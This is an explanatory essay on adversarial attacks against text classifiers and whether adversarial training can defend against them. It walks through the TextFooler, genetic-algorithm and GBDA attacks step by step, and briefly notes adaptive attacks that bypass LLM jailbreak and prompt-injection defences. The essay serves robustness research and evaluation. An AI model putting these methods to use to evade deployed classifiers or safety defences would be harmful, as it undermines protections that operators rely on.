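# Do successful attacks on defended text classifiers show that adversarial training is insufficient?

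## Text classifiers, attacks on them and adversarial training

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Replacing three words of a hostile film review with near-synonyms can change a classifier's label from negative to positive, although a human reader would still call the review negative. An adversarial example is a text edited so that a classifier mislabels it although its true label has not changed. In adversarial training, the developer makes adversarial examples against the model, or slightly shifts the numbers by which the model represents words, and trains the model to give the right label anyway. Most of the published work on defending language models against such edits takes this approach, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022).

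New attacks keep beating adversarially trained classifiers, and researchers disagree about what this shows. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran their own attack and several older ones against six versions of BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, each hardened by a different method. None of the six had been trained on these attacks. The researchers concluded that the models are "not truly robust when facing unforeseen attacks".

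Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) had made a different complaint a year earlier in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. They argued that some attacks succeed only by querying the classifier many times with slightly different versions of a text, and that almost no model stays accurate under that many queries. They called such attacks "especially unfair to defenders", capped the number of queries in their own benchmark, and found adversarial training to be the most effective defence available. In a more recent and even more hopeful overview, *Adversarial Natural Language Processing*, Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025) write that adversarial training also improves a model's handling of new adversarial examples, which is nearly the opposite of what Hou and colleagues concluded.

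### One attack, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that most of this literature uses as a benchmark. TextFooler changes a text only by replacing words. One published example targets an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads a text word by word, and starts from a one-sentence film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

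1. Rank the words. The attacker deletes each of the twelve words in turn, submits what is left, and records how far the classifier's score for "negative" falls. A word whose deletion flips the label outright gets extra weight. Very common words ("the", "in", "are", "from") then drop out of the ranking, which leaves eight.
2. List candidates for the top word. These are the (at most) 50 nearest words in a set of word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar use near one another. The embeddings here come from a method that pulls synonyms together.
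3. Filter the candidates. A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word. The attacker also puts it into the sentence and compares the old and new sentences with a second neural network that scores similarity of meaning, discarding any candidate that falls below a threshold.
4. Replace. If some surviving candidate flips the label, the attacker takes the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and the attack is over. Otherwise the attacker keeps the candidate that lowers the "negative" score most and goes on to the next word in the ranking.

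In this review, the attack replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". Changing three of the twelve words flipped the LSTM's label. If the attack had run out of ranked words before the label flipped, it would have failed on this text.

Most of TextFooler's effect comes from its ranking of words. On a set of such short reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, with an average of 166 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

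The similarity filter is a weaker part of the design because it substitutes for human judgement during the attack. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, found that TextFooler had in one case replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing". This turns a favourable sentence into an unfavourable one, so a classifier is right to change its label.

This method is still in use. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla, lists TextFooler among the standard baselines, and *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still measures a word's importance by removing it and observing how the output changes.

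### Why the search is never exhaustive

The perturbation set of a text contains every altered version that the attacker may use. For word replacement, it grows exponentially with the length of the text. A text with N replaceable words and M possible substitutes for each has (M+1)^N − 1 altered versions, as Yoo and Qi (2021) note in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. A short text with ten replaceable words and seven synonyms for each therefore has 8^10 versions, or about 1.07 billion, including the original. A classifier that answered a thousand queries a second would need about twelve days to process them all. With a hundred such words, a modest number for a full-length film review, the count is about 2 × 10^90.

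A greedy attack like TextFooler checks only a small part of this set. In the ten-word case, it submits ten shortened texts to rank the words and at most seventy texts with a synonym in place. It also never undoes a replacement, so it can miss adversarial examples. In a small example from Ivgi and Berant, the best first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, and the second best lowers it to 0.65. The greedy attack chooses the first and finds no adversarial example along that path. The two adversarial examples in the set, at 0.40 and 0.45, are both one step further along the path it rejected. Ivgi and Berant propose a search method that keeps abandoned paths in a queue and returns to them when the current one turns out worse.

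When an attack fails on a text, there may still be an adversarial example in the part of the perturbation set that the attacker didn't search. Any one attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of texts that a model classifies correctly on every member of the perturbation set.

### What adversarial training tries to minimise

The usual statement of the goal comes from work on images, by Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Written for text, it reads

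$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a text, y is its true label, and D is the distribution the texts come from. S(x) is the perturbation set, f is the classifier with parameters θ, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the altered version of x on which the model does worst. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

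If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly and then drive the loss close to zero, no member of S(x) would fool the model for any training text x. But the developer has to fix S(x) before training starts, and an attacker may use edits that lie outside it. The maximum is also taken over all of S(x), which is too large for any attack to search, so training has to approximate it.

The approximation is fairly natural for images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the loss fastest, takes a step in that direction, moves the result back if it is too far from the original, and repeats. Words are discrete, so the same method cannot move a hundredth of the way from "contrived" to "engineered". Researchers have addressed this problem in two ways.

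### Training on altered words

The direct method, which Yoo and Qi call vanilla adversarial training, is to run an attack on the training texts and add the altered texts to the training data under their original labels. Jin and colleagues tried the simplest form of this by running TextFooler against BERT on the training set, adding the altered texts that fooled BERT, and retraining it. Accuracy after a new TextFooler attack on the short film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, a small gain given that training and testing used the same attack.

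Attacks may succeed partly because of when the developer makes the altered texts used in training. Ivgi and Berant distinguish offline training, in which the developer makes these texts once, against a finished model, from online training, in which the developer makes new ones at every step against the current model. Offline examples become outdated during retraining because they target the weaknesses of the original model.

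Online training takes far longer. Yoo and Qi timed TextFooler at 17,268 seconds for 1,000 long film reviews from the IMDB website. At that rate, one pass over their 20,000 IMDB training reviews would take four days. Their own method, A2T, took 5,988 seconds on the same 1,000 reviews. It ranks all the words from a single gradient computation, where TextFooler needs one query per word, and it uses a lighter similarity filter. To save more time, they generated new attacks on only a fifth of the training set before each pass through the data. They minimise the loss on the original text plus the loss on whatever text the attack returned. This replaces the maximum in the formula with the worst version of the text that a fast greedy search found.

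This form of adversarial training uses only one or a few altered versions of each text, out of a set that may run to billions. It also omits any edits that the training attack cannot make, whether misspellings, paraphrases or synonyms from another word list.

### Training on shifted embeddings

The second way moves the attack inside the model. A neural classifier first turns each word, or piece of a word, into its embedding, and embeddings are continuous, so gradient steps work on them. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea to text with a single step of fixed length in the direction that raises the loss most. PGD takes several steps:

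$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

Here δ is the shift that training adds to the text's embeddings, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α is the step size. The operator Π pulls the shift back whenever it grows longer than ε. With K steps, each training update takes K forward and backward passes through the network, and PGD trains the model only on the final shift. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradients for the model's parameters, which each of these passes can also produce with almost no extra computation. It averages them over all K steps and updates the model once, so the model learns from every shift.

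Developers still use FreeLB, but the time its extra passes take can still deter them. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on logical reasoning, used it on a smaller model and dropped it on the larger one to save training time.

It was unclear from the start whether training on shifted word embeddings counts as a defence. Miyato and colleagues noted that a shifted embedding corresponds to no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer, so their method was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". They offered it as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text. Zhu and colleagues also set security aside, but they described their embedding-space adversary as "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could.

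Adversarial training that shifts word embeddings can reach a synonym only if ε, the limit on the size of the shift, is at least as large as the distance between the two words' embeddings. Li and colleagues note that ε is usually very small, about 0.01, and they got better protection by removing the limit. However, a large enough shift represents a text whose label should change. Shifts of any size also leave the number of embeddings unchanged, so they can't represent adding, deleting or splitting a word.

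Hou and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier defences to two shortcuts: developers either generated altered texts offline or perturbed the embeddings. If they are right, the fault lies in how people have carried out adversarial training, and the objective itself may be sound. Their remedy is still adversarial training, but with the TextGrad attack run during training.

### Two ways to score an attack

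Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts that the attack makes the classifier get wrong, counting only texts it originally got right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

If a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly and an attack flips 63 of those 90, the attack success rate is 63/90, or 70%. Accuracy under attack is 27/100, or 27%, because the ten reviews the classifier had already mislabeled still count as wrong. Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate, here 0.90 × 0.30. The figures that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler fit this formula. The attack lowered an LSTM's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 96.0% to 2.1%, and (96.0 − 2.1)/96.0 gives their reported success rate of 97.8%.

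It is useful to look at both attack success rate and accuracy under attack, because a lower success rate doesn't always mean higher accuracy. Suppose a second classifier gets 80 of the 100 reviews right and the attack flips 53 of them. Its attack success rate is 66%, which looks better than the first classifier's 70%, but both classifiers still get 27 reviews right under attack. Authors also define success rate loosely, often as successes divided by attempts. If someone counted the ten reviews that the first classifier already got wrong as attempts, its 70% would become 63%, even though neither the model nor the attack had changed.

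### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what attackers may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. Attackers are mainly divided by knowledge into white-box attackers, who have the model itself, including its parameters, and black-box attackers, who can only submit texts and read the output. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it gets more information than some attackers would have, because it receives the classifier's confidence scores along with the label. A spammer who learns only whether a message got through could not carry out the ranking step as Jin and colleagues describe it. TextGrad is a white-box attack that uses the model's gradients.

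This matters for the dispute between Hou and colleagues and Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues allow an attacker 50 queries for each word of the text, or 2,200 for an average 44-word item in AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. That limit is sensible for a black-box attacker, because the owner of a classifier can count queries and cut someone off. It does little to restrict an attacker who has a copy of the model and can run it in private for as long as they like, so the objection about unfair query counts does not apply directly to TextGrad. A limit on edits applies to both kinds of attacker, and Hou and colleagues allowed their attacks to change at most a quarter of a text.

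## What a successful attack proves about a trained model

Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. For n test texts,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the classifier f labels x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and S(x_i) here includes the original text. A single mislabelled version makes the minimum 0, even if the classifier labels thousands of others correctly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines the complementary quantity, robust error, as the probability that an example has at least one misclassified version in its perturbation set.

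Accuracy under attack is higher than a model's true robust accuracy whenever the attack fails on an input that has an adversarial example. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call this gap the model's "obscurity" to the attack, though they measure it in loss rather than accuracy. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model has few adversarial examples or many that this attack can't find.

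A successful attack produces an altered text that anyone can feed to the classifier. If readers agree that the alteration has not changed the true label, the original text permanently stops counting as robust, and the upper bound on robust accuracy falls by 1/n for a test set of n texts. A failed attack leaves the bound unchanged. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker has to demonstrate only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that no way exists. Only exhaustive search or a proof can establish a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes certificates as lower bounds on robustness and attacks as upper bounds.

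Failed attacks count as evidence, but their weight depends on how likely they were to find an error. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A directed search is far more likely to find one. When several quite different searches stop finding new errors, there is some reason to think that the measured figure is close to the true one.

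### A bound from two attacks

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test texts correctly. Attack X fools it on 200 of the 900 and attack Y on 500, so its accuracy is 70% under X and 40% under Y. Both attacks succeed on 150 of the same texts, so together they fool it on 550. The classifier labels the other 350 correctly under both attacks, so its robust accuracy is at most 35%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend counting text by text in this way rather than reporting only the most damaging attack. The choice can change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose a second classifier also labels 900 texts correctly, and X fools it on 300 and Y on 400, with no overlap. The second classifier looks better than the first if each is judged by its worst single attack, with 50% against 40%, but its bound is lower when counted text by text, at 20% against 35%.

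The 35% bound holds only if every successful attack is valid. Suppose human readers check the 550 texts and find that an attack kept the true label in only 60% of them, or 330. The other 220 no longer count as successes, so the bound rises to (900 − 330)/1,000, or 57%, though the classifier is no more robust than before. Some of those 220 texts may have valid adversarial examples that neither X nor Y found, so 57% is still only an upper bound. It applies to these 1,000 texts, and generalising to new texts from the same source adds a sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

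Both figures can be correct because they refer to different perturbation sets. If a developer claims that a classifier's label will survive every substitution on a fixed word list, 35% is the relevant bound. But this may be the wrong standard if the list allows swaps that reverse the meaning. The 57% bound covers only the versions whose correct label stays the same, and somebody has to read the texts to compute it.

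### Four conclusions from one success

The claim "this model is not robust" covers one set of parameters and one perturbation set, and valid successful attacks are enough to prove it. The number required depends on what the developer promised. One valid success refutes a promise of no errors. If attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy to 57% on the 1,000 texts, they refute a promise of 80% but not one of 50%.

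To show that a training recipe (a particular combination of training attack, search effort, data, model and settings) fails, the evidence has to include several models trained by that recipe, preferably on more than one data set, because one defeated model might be an unlucky run. It also has to include an undefended model for comparison. If the same attacks leave the undefended model with 5% accuracy and the defended one with 57%, the recipe has clearly made those attacks harder. It is less certain whether the recipe has removed errors or only made them harder to find, because both figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and the difference between two upper bounds doesn't bound the true improvement.

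The claim that adversarial training cannot suffice covers every training recipe, including those nobody has tried, so a list of broken models doesn't establish it, however long the list. Establishing it would require a proof that applies to all recipes, or at least a consistent pattern in which robust accuracy levels off too low even as developers strengthen the training attack, widen the perturbation set, add data and enlarge the model.

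A successful attack does not by itself show that adversarial training is insufficient for a particular use. That also depends on what attackers can see, how often they can try, how much harm an error does and what other defenses they face. Carlini and colleagues note that a test of one particular spam detector, against senders with no direct access to the model, should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision. If a filter stops 95% of attacked messages and an attacker who needs only one to get through sends a hundred, the probability of success is 99.4%, assuming the outcomes are independent. A filter with high robust accuracy on a benchmark may therefore be useless against an attacker who keeps trying, while one with low robust accuracy may be adequate if attackers can barely probe it.

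Hou and colleagues concluded only that their six hardened models were not robust. Those six failures alone don't support the much larger claim that adversarial training is insufficient.

### When the attack is simply stronger

Defenders often reply that the successful attack was stronger than any a defence could reasonably face. Li and colleagues made this argument about attacks that need many queries.

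If the new attack uses the same edits as the old one and only searches better, it finds errors that the classifier was already making when the weaker attack missed them. The parameters are fixed once training ends, and so is the set of altered texts that the classifier gets wrong. The reply therefore fails as a defence of the claim that this model is robust. Athalye and colleagues likewise argue that if finding an adversarial example takes one second on one model and ten on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, the model that takes ten seconds is no more robust. They consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

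This argument has a limit. Encryption protects secrets because breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, and few people would call that protection illusory. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but they set a high bar. They do not count a defence as protection of this kind if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

A cap on queries is easier to justify, and Athalye and colleagues list query access among the things that a threat model may restrict. But a developer who relies on the cap is making a different claim, about what an attacker can find within a set number of queries. That depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model. The claim can become false when someone publishes a search that needs fewer queries, even if the classifier hasn't changed and the attacker stays within the cap.

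An attack does not refute a defence's claims if it uses edits that the defence never covered. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the defender's stated threat model, and write that success outside it is useful research but "is not a break of the defense". For example, a misspelling attack can't refute a developer's claim that a classifier withstands synonym substitutions. It may still show that the claim was too narrow and that the product will fail in use, since real spammers will misspell freely.

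Adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the worst case, and developers can replace that attack. If a better search finds errors that the old one missed, they can train the model with the better search. The model's defeat then counts against the old approximation, which weakens the claim that adversarial training cannot suffice.

How well this argument supports adversarial training depends on how much compute stronger attacks need. Uesato and colleagues observe that adversarial training would not be practical on image models without usable gradients, because gradient-free attacks are orders of magnitude less efficient. Text classifiers already have a similar problem, because attacks such as TextFooler are slow to run during training. If every stronger attack needed too much compute to run during training, adversarial training would fall short in practice even though its objective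 was sound.

### Defences for image classifiers in 2018

Researchers now judge defences by rules that come mostly from work on image models, where many published defences failed. In these tests, the perturbation set limits how far the attacker may change each pixel. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is about 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

Uesato and colleagues re-attacked defences that had done well in their original evaluations. One of their methods, SPSA, needs no gradient. It compares the classifier's output at pairs of nearby images, uses the difference to estimate how to change the image, and repeats.

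| Defence | Images | Accuracy in original type of test | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting each image towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 75% | under 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| A neural network that removes perturbations | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |

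The network that removes perturbations had won a competition in which it faced more than a hundred attacks, but none of the attackers knew which defence they faced. Uesato and colleagues treated that network and the classifier behind it as a single model, ran ordinary PGD on the combined model, and reduced its accuracy to zero.

SPSA barely changed the measured robustness of the adversarially trained model. On its own, it left the model with 51% accuracy, compared with 47% under PGD, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this "far from conclusive", but they count adversarial training among the few techniques that seemed to reduce real errors.

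Athalye and colleagues reached much the same result on a sample they had not picked for weakness. They took the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers without offering a proof. Seven relied on making gradients useless. The attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, all within the threat models that the defences' developers had stated. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not push either below its claimed accuracy. One was the PGD method of Madry and colleagues, with 47% accuracy under attack. The other, a variant that needs less computation, had claimed only about 16%, with pixel shifts half as large.

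With accuracy at 47%, the attacker still succeeds on more than half the images. Athalye and colleagues add that training against one measure of pixel change gives only limited protection against others. But the result shows that a defence can keep most of its claimed benefit under a thorough attack, so the failure of the other defences doesn't mean that every defence will fail.

One of the seven shows that a particular version of adversarial training can fail even when the general method works. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, which is lower than plain adversarial training achieves on the same task. They attribute this to the attack used in training, which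 worked poorly against the encoding, so the model had learned to resist a weak attack.

### Gradient masking

Seven of those nine defences owed their scores to gradient masking. A classifier masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them. Athalye and colleagues trace the effect to three sources: steps that have no proper gradient, such as rounding; randomness, which makes each sampled gradient misleading; and very long computations, in which gradients vanish or explode. An attacker can get round all three, for example by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation or by averaging gradients over many random draws.

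Signs of gradient masking include a black-box attack doing better than a white-box one, even though the white-box attacker has strictly more information, one large step working better than many small ones, and random guessing finding errors that the gradient attack missed. Thermometer encoding showed the first sign in its developers' own results, where images made to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the direct white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

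Defensive distillation shows how masking can arise. The developer trains one network, records its class probabilities for the training examples, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities. Throughout, the developer divides each network's raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities, then sets T back to 1 after training. If the raw scores of two classes differ by 40, the favoured class has a probability of 88% at T = 20, and a small change in the text moves that probability noticeably. At T = 1 the same scores give a probability that differs from 100% by about 4 parts in 10^18, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its gradient to zero. The network assigns the same label at both temperatures, and the same altered inputs would change that label.

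In *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Soll, Hinz and colleagues tested defensive distillation on small convolutional networks trained on AG News articles and Amazon film reviews. They used four distillation temperatures and attacked the networks by inserting, replacing and deleting words. The attack succeeded on 96.1% to 98.1% of attempts against distilled networks and on slightly over 98% against undistilled ones. On the film reviews, it needed an average of 17 to 19 edits against distilled networks, compared with about 15 against the undistilled network. Distillation also reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 88.5% to between 78.0% and 82.5%.

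The attack in this experiment used gradients only to decide which word to try next, and a rough ordering is enough for that. TextFooler uses no gradients. Masking gradients therefore protects text classifiers less than image classifiers, though a defence can get a similar effect by hiding the confidence scores TextFooler uses or making them less precise, as some voting ensembles do.

Adversarial training can itself produce masking. On images, training against a single-step gradient attack may teach the network to make that step misleading, which lowers the training loss without removing the errors. Uesato and colleagues were checking for this when they ran SPSA against the PGD-trained model. The same check makes sense for text classifiers trained on single-step shifts of word embeddings, such as those of Miyato and colleagues.

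### Attacks made for the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues turned this into a set of practical rules. They say tests with ready-made attacks have "very limited utility" because those attacks were tuned to earlier defences. They also warn against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in training, because the model may have adapted to that particular attack. By that rule, even the small gain that Jin and colleagues got from retraining BERT on TextFooler examples probably overstates how well the defence works.

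Developers began testing their defences adaptively, but this was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences, most of which had passed adaptive tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. The developers had typically reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without asking what would break their own.

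Several of the thirteen defenses included adversarial training. One of them, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. With adversarial training added, it kept 50% accuracy under attack. An attack that averaged the gradient over 40 random deletions lowered this to 32%, while plain adversarial training on the same kind of network keeps more than 40%. Tramèr and colleagues found the same thing in many such combinations, and concluded that a model trained against an attack that can't reliably find errors will not resist an attack that can.

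Another of the thirteen defences trained a separate detector for each class against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues expected it to hold because its developers "seemed to have done everything right". A better-aimed attack reduced one version from 30% to 11% and another from 55% to 37%. They had no proof that 37% was close to the true figure, but argued that it was because the defence was simple and showed no sign of masking. They also found that extra iterations and restarts gained only about one more percentage point, and failed attacks like these can support a conclusion without proving it.

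Tramèr and colleagues "do not wish to claim" that the techniques have no merit, and they say some version of them may well improve robustness. Their finding is about thirteen evaluations, so it is stronger evidence against trusting a developer's reported figure than against any method.

The pattern has since recurred outside images. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for seven defences of neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and found that most were little or no better than an undefended network. This is good evidence that the defences had been poorly tested, but because the study left out adversarial training, it shows almost nothing about that method.

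Recent work on language models repeats the rule that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the specific defence. Nasr and colleagues studied twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce harmful output, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model will read. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had found success rates near zero. They consider current testing worse than the testing of image models was a decade earlier, because many developers only reuse a fixed list of old attack prompts. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also insists on adaptive attacks. These defences protect systems that write free text, so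 their failure rates don't carry over to classifiers with a fixed set of labels, but the rule about testing with adaptive attacks still applies.

The more recent *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the same defences. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of adaptive ones. The adaptive tests covered only 40 cases per model, drawn from cases already known to be vulnerable, so 50% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. The paper attributes the brittleness of adversarial training to training examples that cover too few attack strategies. This is a criticism of particular training recipes, and the natural remedy is a wider range of examples.

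*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across models, data sets and adaptive attackers and also remain efficient and accurate. This fairly describes how reviewers reward work, but the logical asymmetry remains, because one successful attack can disprove a claim that a defence holds in the worst case. Defenders can avoid much of the penalty by claiming less. Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, with an accuracy figure and a stated limit on the attacker. An example is "At least 60% robust accuracy on this test set against substitutions from this list". To refute that claim, an attacker would have to produce valid errors on enough texts to push accuracy below 60%, so one clever example wouldn't be enough.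 Attackers should limit their claims too, since breaking one version of one model supports a conclusion only about that version.

### How much data robust learning needs

One argument applies to every training recipe. Schmidt and colleagues proved that in some settings, a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is not large enough for robust accuracy.

Their simplest setting has two classes, each a cloud of points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, and the random noise in each coordinate is larger, about d^(1/4). The attacker may shift every coordinate by at most ε. The learner multiplies each coordinate of a new point by a weight, adds the results, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

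A single labelled example, used directly as the weights, already classifies 99% of unaltered points correctly. The weighted sum for a typical point is about d, and the noise mostly cancels out. An attacker prevents this cancellation by shifting each coordinate by ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, which reduces it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Because the weights are mostly noise, this reduction is roughly ε × d × d^(1/4). It exceeds the original sum of d when ε is larger than d^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when d is 10,000. Averaging n examples shrinks the noise in the weights by a factor of √n, so withstanding the attack takes about ε²√d examples, ignoring constants. With ε fixed, a hundredfold increase in dimensions requires about ten times as many examples, while 99% accuracy on unaltered points still requires only one.

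Schmidt and colleagues then prove that no other learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the same answer. Adversarial training would fail in such a setting, but so would every other method, and the remedy would be more data. Even this result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training in particular is at fault.

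The conclusion also depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second setting, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs only one example. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, also reports that the amount of extra data required varies with the distribution. Neither setting resembles word substitution, and the theorem does not give the number of extra examples needed for text. A rough equivalent of rounding for text would be to replace every word in a group of synonyms with the same symbol, so that swapping words within the group would not change the classifier's input.

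Experiments by Schmidt and colleagues suggest how a shortage of data shows up in an adversarially trained model. Their CIFAR-10 network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% under attack. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off well before accuracy under attack did as the training set grew. If lack of data explains some of the defeats on text, text classifiers trained on progressively larger labelled sets should show the same pattern.

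## Word-substitution attacks not used in training

In an early test of adversarial training against word substitution, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found no benefit from it. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, they attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews with 90% accuracy. Their attack is a genetic algorithm that starts with 60 altered versions of a review. In each generation, it selects pairs of versions, favouring those closest to flipping the label. It combines each pair into a new version by taking each word at random from one or the other, then replaces one more word. The attack stops when the label flips or after 20 generations, and it may change at most a fifth of the words. It succeeded on 97% of reviews, compared with 52% for the same word replacements without combining versions.

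Alzantot and colleagues then made 1,000 adversarial examples from the training reviews, added them to the 25,000 originals and trained a new LSTM from scratch. The new model labelled nearly all of those 1,000 examples correctly, but on test reviews it was no harder to attack than the old one. They took this as a sign that their attack's substitutions are varied.

This experiment is weak evidence against adversarial training. The researchers called it preliminary and gave no success rate for the retrained model. The altered reviews made up under 4% of that model's training data, and all of them were made to fool a model that the researchers then discarded. The researchers may have used so few because the attack was slow. At 43.5 seconds per successful example, altering all 25,000 reviews would have taken about twelve and a half days.

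Yoo and Qi, who did find a benefit, changed several of these conditions at once. They used more examples, renewed them during training, and started from BERT instead of an untrained LSTM. It isn't clear which change mattered most. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Meng and Wattenhofer (2020) used older kinds of network and still found that adversarial training improved robustness against their own attack. Hou and colleagues list the training examples from that paper among those made offline. Some gain therefore seems possible without a pre-trained model or fresh examples.

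Training a model on one attack can also protect it against another. This is called robustness transfer, and it can work in only one direction. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) introduced an attack that samples random word edits and favours fluent results. On IMDB, a model trained on the genetic attack's examples could not withstand this sampling attack, but training on the sampling attack's examples lowered the genetic attack's success rate. A developer who tried only the first combination would conclude that robustness doesn't transfer.

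### Attacks that follow gradients

The genetic attack, like TextFooler, is a black-box attack. A white-box attacker also has gradients, but can't apply them to words directly. GBDA, the attack introduced in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021), instead uses gradients to search for a probability distribution from which it can draw many adversarial examples.

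1. Set up a grid of scores, Θ, with one row for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text and one column for each token in the model's vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into the probabilities of the tokens that could stand in that position. The original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all the others with 0. With BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, the original therefore starts with a probability of about 84% or 99%.
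2. Draw a blurred text. The attack adds random noise g to the scores and computes a weight for each token j at each position i:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij}=\frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

The attack gives the classifier a weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. With a small temperature T, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the input is close to a real text. The attack then computes a loss with three parts. The first falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, the second rises as a language model assigns the text a lower probability, and the third rises as the text's meaning, measured by a neural network, moves away from the original. The attack adjusts Θ by gradient descent and repeats these steps, 100 times in all. It then draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first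 one the classifier mislabels.

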